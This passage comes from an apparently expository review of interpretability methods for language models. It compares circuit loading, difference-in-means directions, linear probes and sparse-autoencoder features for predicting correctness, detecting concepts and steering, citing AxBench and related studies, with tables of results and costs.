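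For each model, they used attribution patching between a sum and its sign-flipped version ("44 − 22 =") to find the 1% of feedforward neurons that mattered most for digits. They measured the model's preference between its own two answers, so they didn't need to know the correct ones. They then added up the same neurons' scores on each worded problem and called the total the loading.

The models almost always got problems with a low loading wrong. Success was more likely with a high loading but far from certain, so the method predicts failure better than success. Circuits found on digit problems that the models couldn't solve had no predictive value, which suggests that the loading measures whether a model is using a working procedure, not just whether certain neurons are active.

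In Llama-3.1-8B, the loading predicted correctness as well as or better than two probes trained to do so on digit problems. The simplest alternative, entropy (the model's uncertainty about its next token), was a better single predictor. Entropy accounted for 11.9% of the variation in correctness in English, 20.4% in Spanish and 11.1% in Italian, compared with 11.0%, 5.3% and 6.0% for the loading. The loading still added some information beyond entropy in every language.

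### Simpler tools for detection

Researchers often want to detect something in a text or hidden state, such as a topic or a harmful request, without explaining the model's answer. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection with 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma-2 models. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained it. The test examples included difficult negatives that used a related word in another sense. For the concept of baseball bats, one might be about the animals.

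The strongest method was also one of the simplest. It takes the average hidden state with the concept minus the average without it,

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

and scores a new state by $h \cdot w$. Wu and colleagues also tested steering, in which they added such a direction to the hidden states to make the model write about the concept. A language model rated the resulting texts for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, giving an overall score from 0 to 2.

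| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag-of-words | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – |
| Gradient × input | 0.246 | – |

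The probe was nearly the best method for detecting concepts and one of the worst for steering, so success at one is a poor guide to success at the other. Bag-of-words detected concepts almost as well as the probe without looking inside the model, which means that the vocabulary was enough to identify most of them. The gradient methods did worse than chance, so their scores still contain information. But those scores measure how much a word moves a classifier's output, which is different from how strongly the text expresses a concept.

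Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test of detection on 113 datasets, with labels such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline made the front page. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B. They asked whether adding probes on sparse-autoencoder features to a set of five ordinary kinds of classifier would help. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data, so lucky test results could not determine which method was chosen.

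With plenty of data, the procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected the features to help in harder conditions, so they tried as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, and wrong labels for up to half the data. None of these conditions gave the autoencoder probes a consistent advantage.

On eight datasets with altered test examples, ordinary logistic regression generally did better than probes built on features. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 on the same text translated into French. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the original examples but did not indicate that the feature would do worse in French.

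The comparison also depended on how much effort the researchers put into the ordinary probes. Autoencoder probes that read only the last token won on 2.2% of datasets. Those that could combine information from all the tokens won on 19.6% of a set of 60 datasets, but this fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could combine tokens too.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimated autoencoders for steering. They matched features to users' topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches from each forum and adjusted the steering strength for each one. On several forums, steering with these features scored close to AxBench's figure for LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, but prompting still did better. The LoRA figure came from AxBench's original concepts, and the new topics were easier, since prompting also scored higher on them.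 The result shows that some features steer well, but finding them took labelled data, which autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary.

The detection studies are consistent with Huang and colleagues' findings. A mechanistic explanation might use autoencoder features as units, but a feature alone doesn't explain how the model reaches an answer. AxBench and the results on the 113 datasets show that these features are seldom better than probes at detection, the task probes are trained for. Huang and colleagues show that causal evidence can help a researcher decide where to put a probe.

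### What the methods cost

| Method | Labelled examples | Computation for one new input | What a person supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | None | One forward pass per answer token | Which tokens to count |
| Correctness probe | 2,048 on most tasks, half of them wrong answers | Half a forward pass to one per answer token | Layer and position |
| Counterfactual simulation | 10,000 pairs made from 1,024 correct answers | One forward pass per answer token, for each comparison prompt | An algorithm for the task |
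| Circuit loading | None | Answers to two versions of the problem, and a backward pass | A format in which the model does well |
| Difference in means | 144 per concept | One forward pass | A description of the concept |
| Gradient × input, as a detector | 144 per concept | A forward and a backward pass | A description of the concept |

Labels can be very cheap when a language model writes the examples. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each, so 144 cost less than a cent. Wrong answers are harder to collect if a model rarely makes mistakes, but counterfactual simulation doesn't need any.

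The method's disadvantage is the amount of computation it needs. For price questions, Huang and colleagues generated 98 tokens per answer. With ten comparison prompts, that would take 980 forward passes, compared with 98 for a confidence score. They didn't run the method on a model with 70 billion parameters because it required too much computation. These figures exclude the training for distributed alignment search, which needs backward passes through the model and a search over layers, positions and numbers of directions.

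Human effort is harder to count. Huang and colleagues started with algorithms that others had already proposed and tested, so their figures leave out most of the work of finding a mechanism. For most forums, Jørgensen and Hansen could run their whole procedure within 24 hours on one H100 node, but only because someone else had already trained the autoencoders and thousands of users had tagged the posts.

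### Judging methods by their use

Some researchers think interpretability should be judged by how useful it is on practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that if autoencoders improve our understanding of models, they should help with "a real, hard-to-fake model control or explainability task". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, calls this approach pragmatic and contrasts it with an ambitious approach that aims for complete mechanistic understanding.

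A good argument for the pragmatic position is that researchers can easily feel they understand a network, and can improve measures such as how well an autoencoder reconstructs hidden states, without getting better at predicting or controlling the model. A method is less likely to do well by accident when it is compared with strong alternatives, as the shrinking win rate of the autoencoder probes shows.

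The usual reply is that a benchmark result doesn't show when it will carry over to new inputs. The last-token probe on price questions would have scored best on a benchmark of ordinary prompts, but it became nearly useless when the currency changed. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of such proxy tasks as an open problem in the field, and Kantamneni and colleagues concede that probing is only a proxy for usefulness.

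A pragmatist can answer by adding changed inputs to the benchmark, as both Huang and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues did. This is the right response to any change that someone has thought of. For changes no one has thought of, a mechanistic explanation could in principle help by identifying what the behaviour depends on, but current explanations often don't do this. De Varda and colleagues say they can't yet explain why circuit overlap predicts success or when the relationship will fail, and Rai and colleagues showed that a circuit found on one wording of a task may not work on another.

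An explanation can be more useful, as in one of the 113 datasets, where the task was to tell ChatGPT's writing from human writing. A single autoencoder feature did this with an AUROC of 0.82, and it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues checked the data and found that the ChatGPT texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. A classifier that relies on this difference will probably misjudge a human text that ends with a full stop, even if no benchmark contains one. The researchers could have found this without the autoencoder, because an ordinary logistic-regression probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text.
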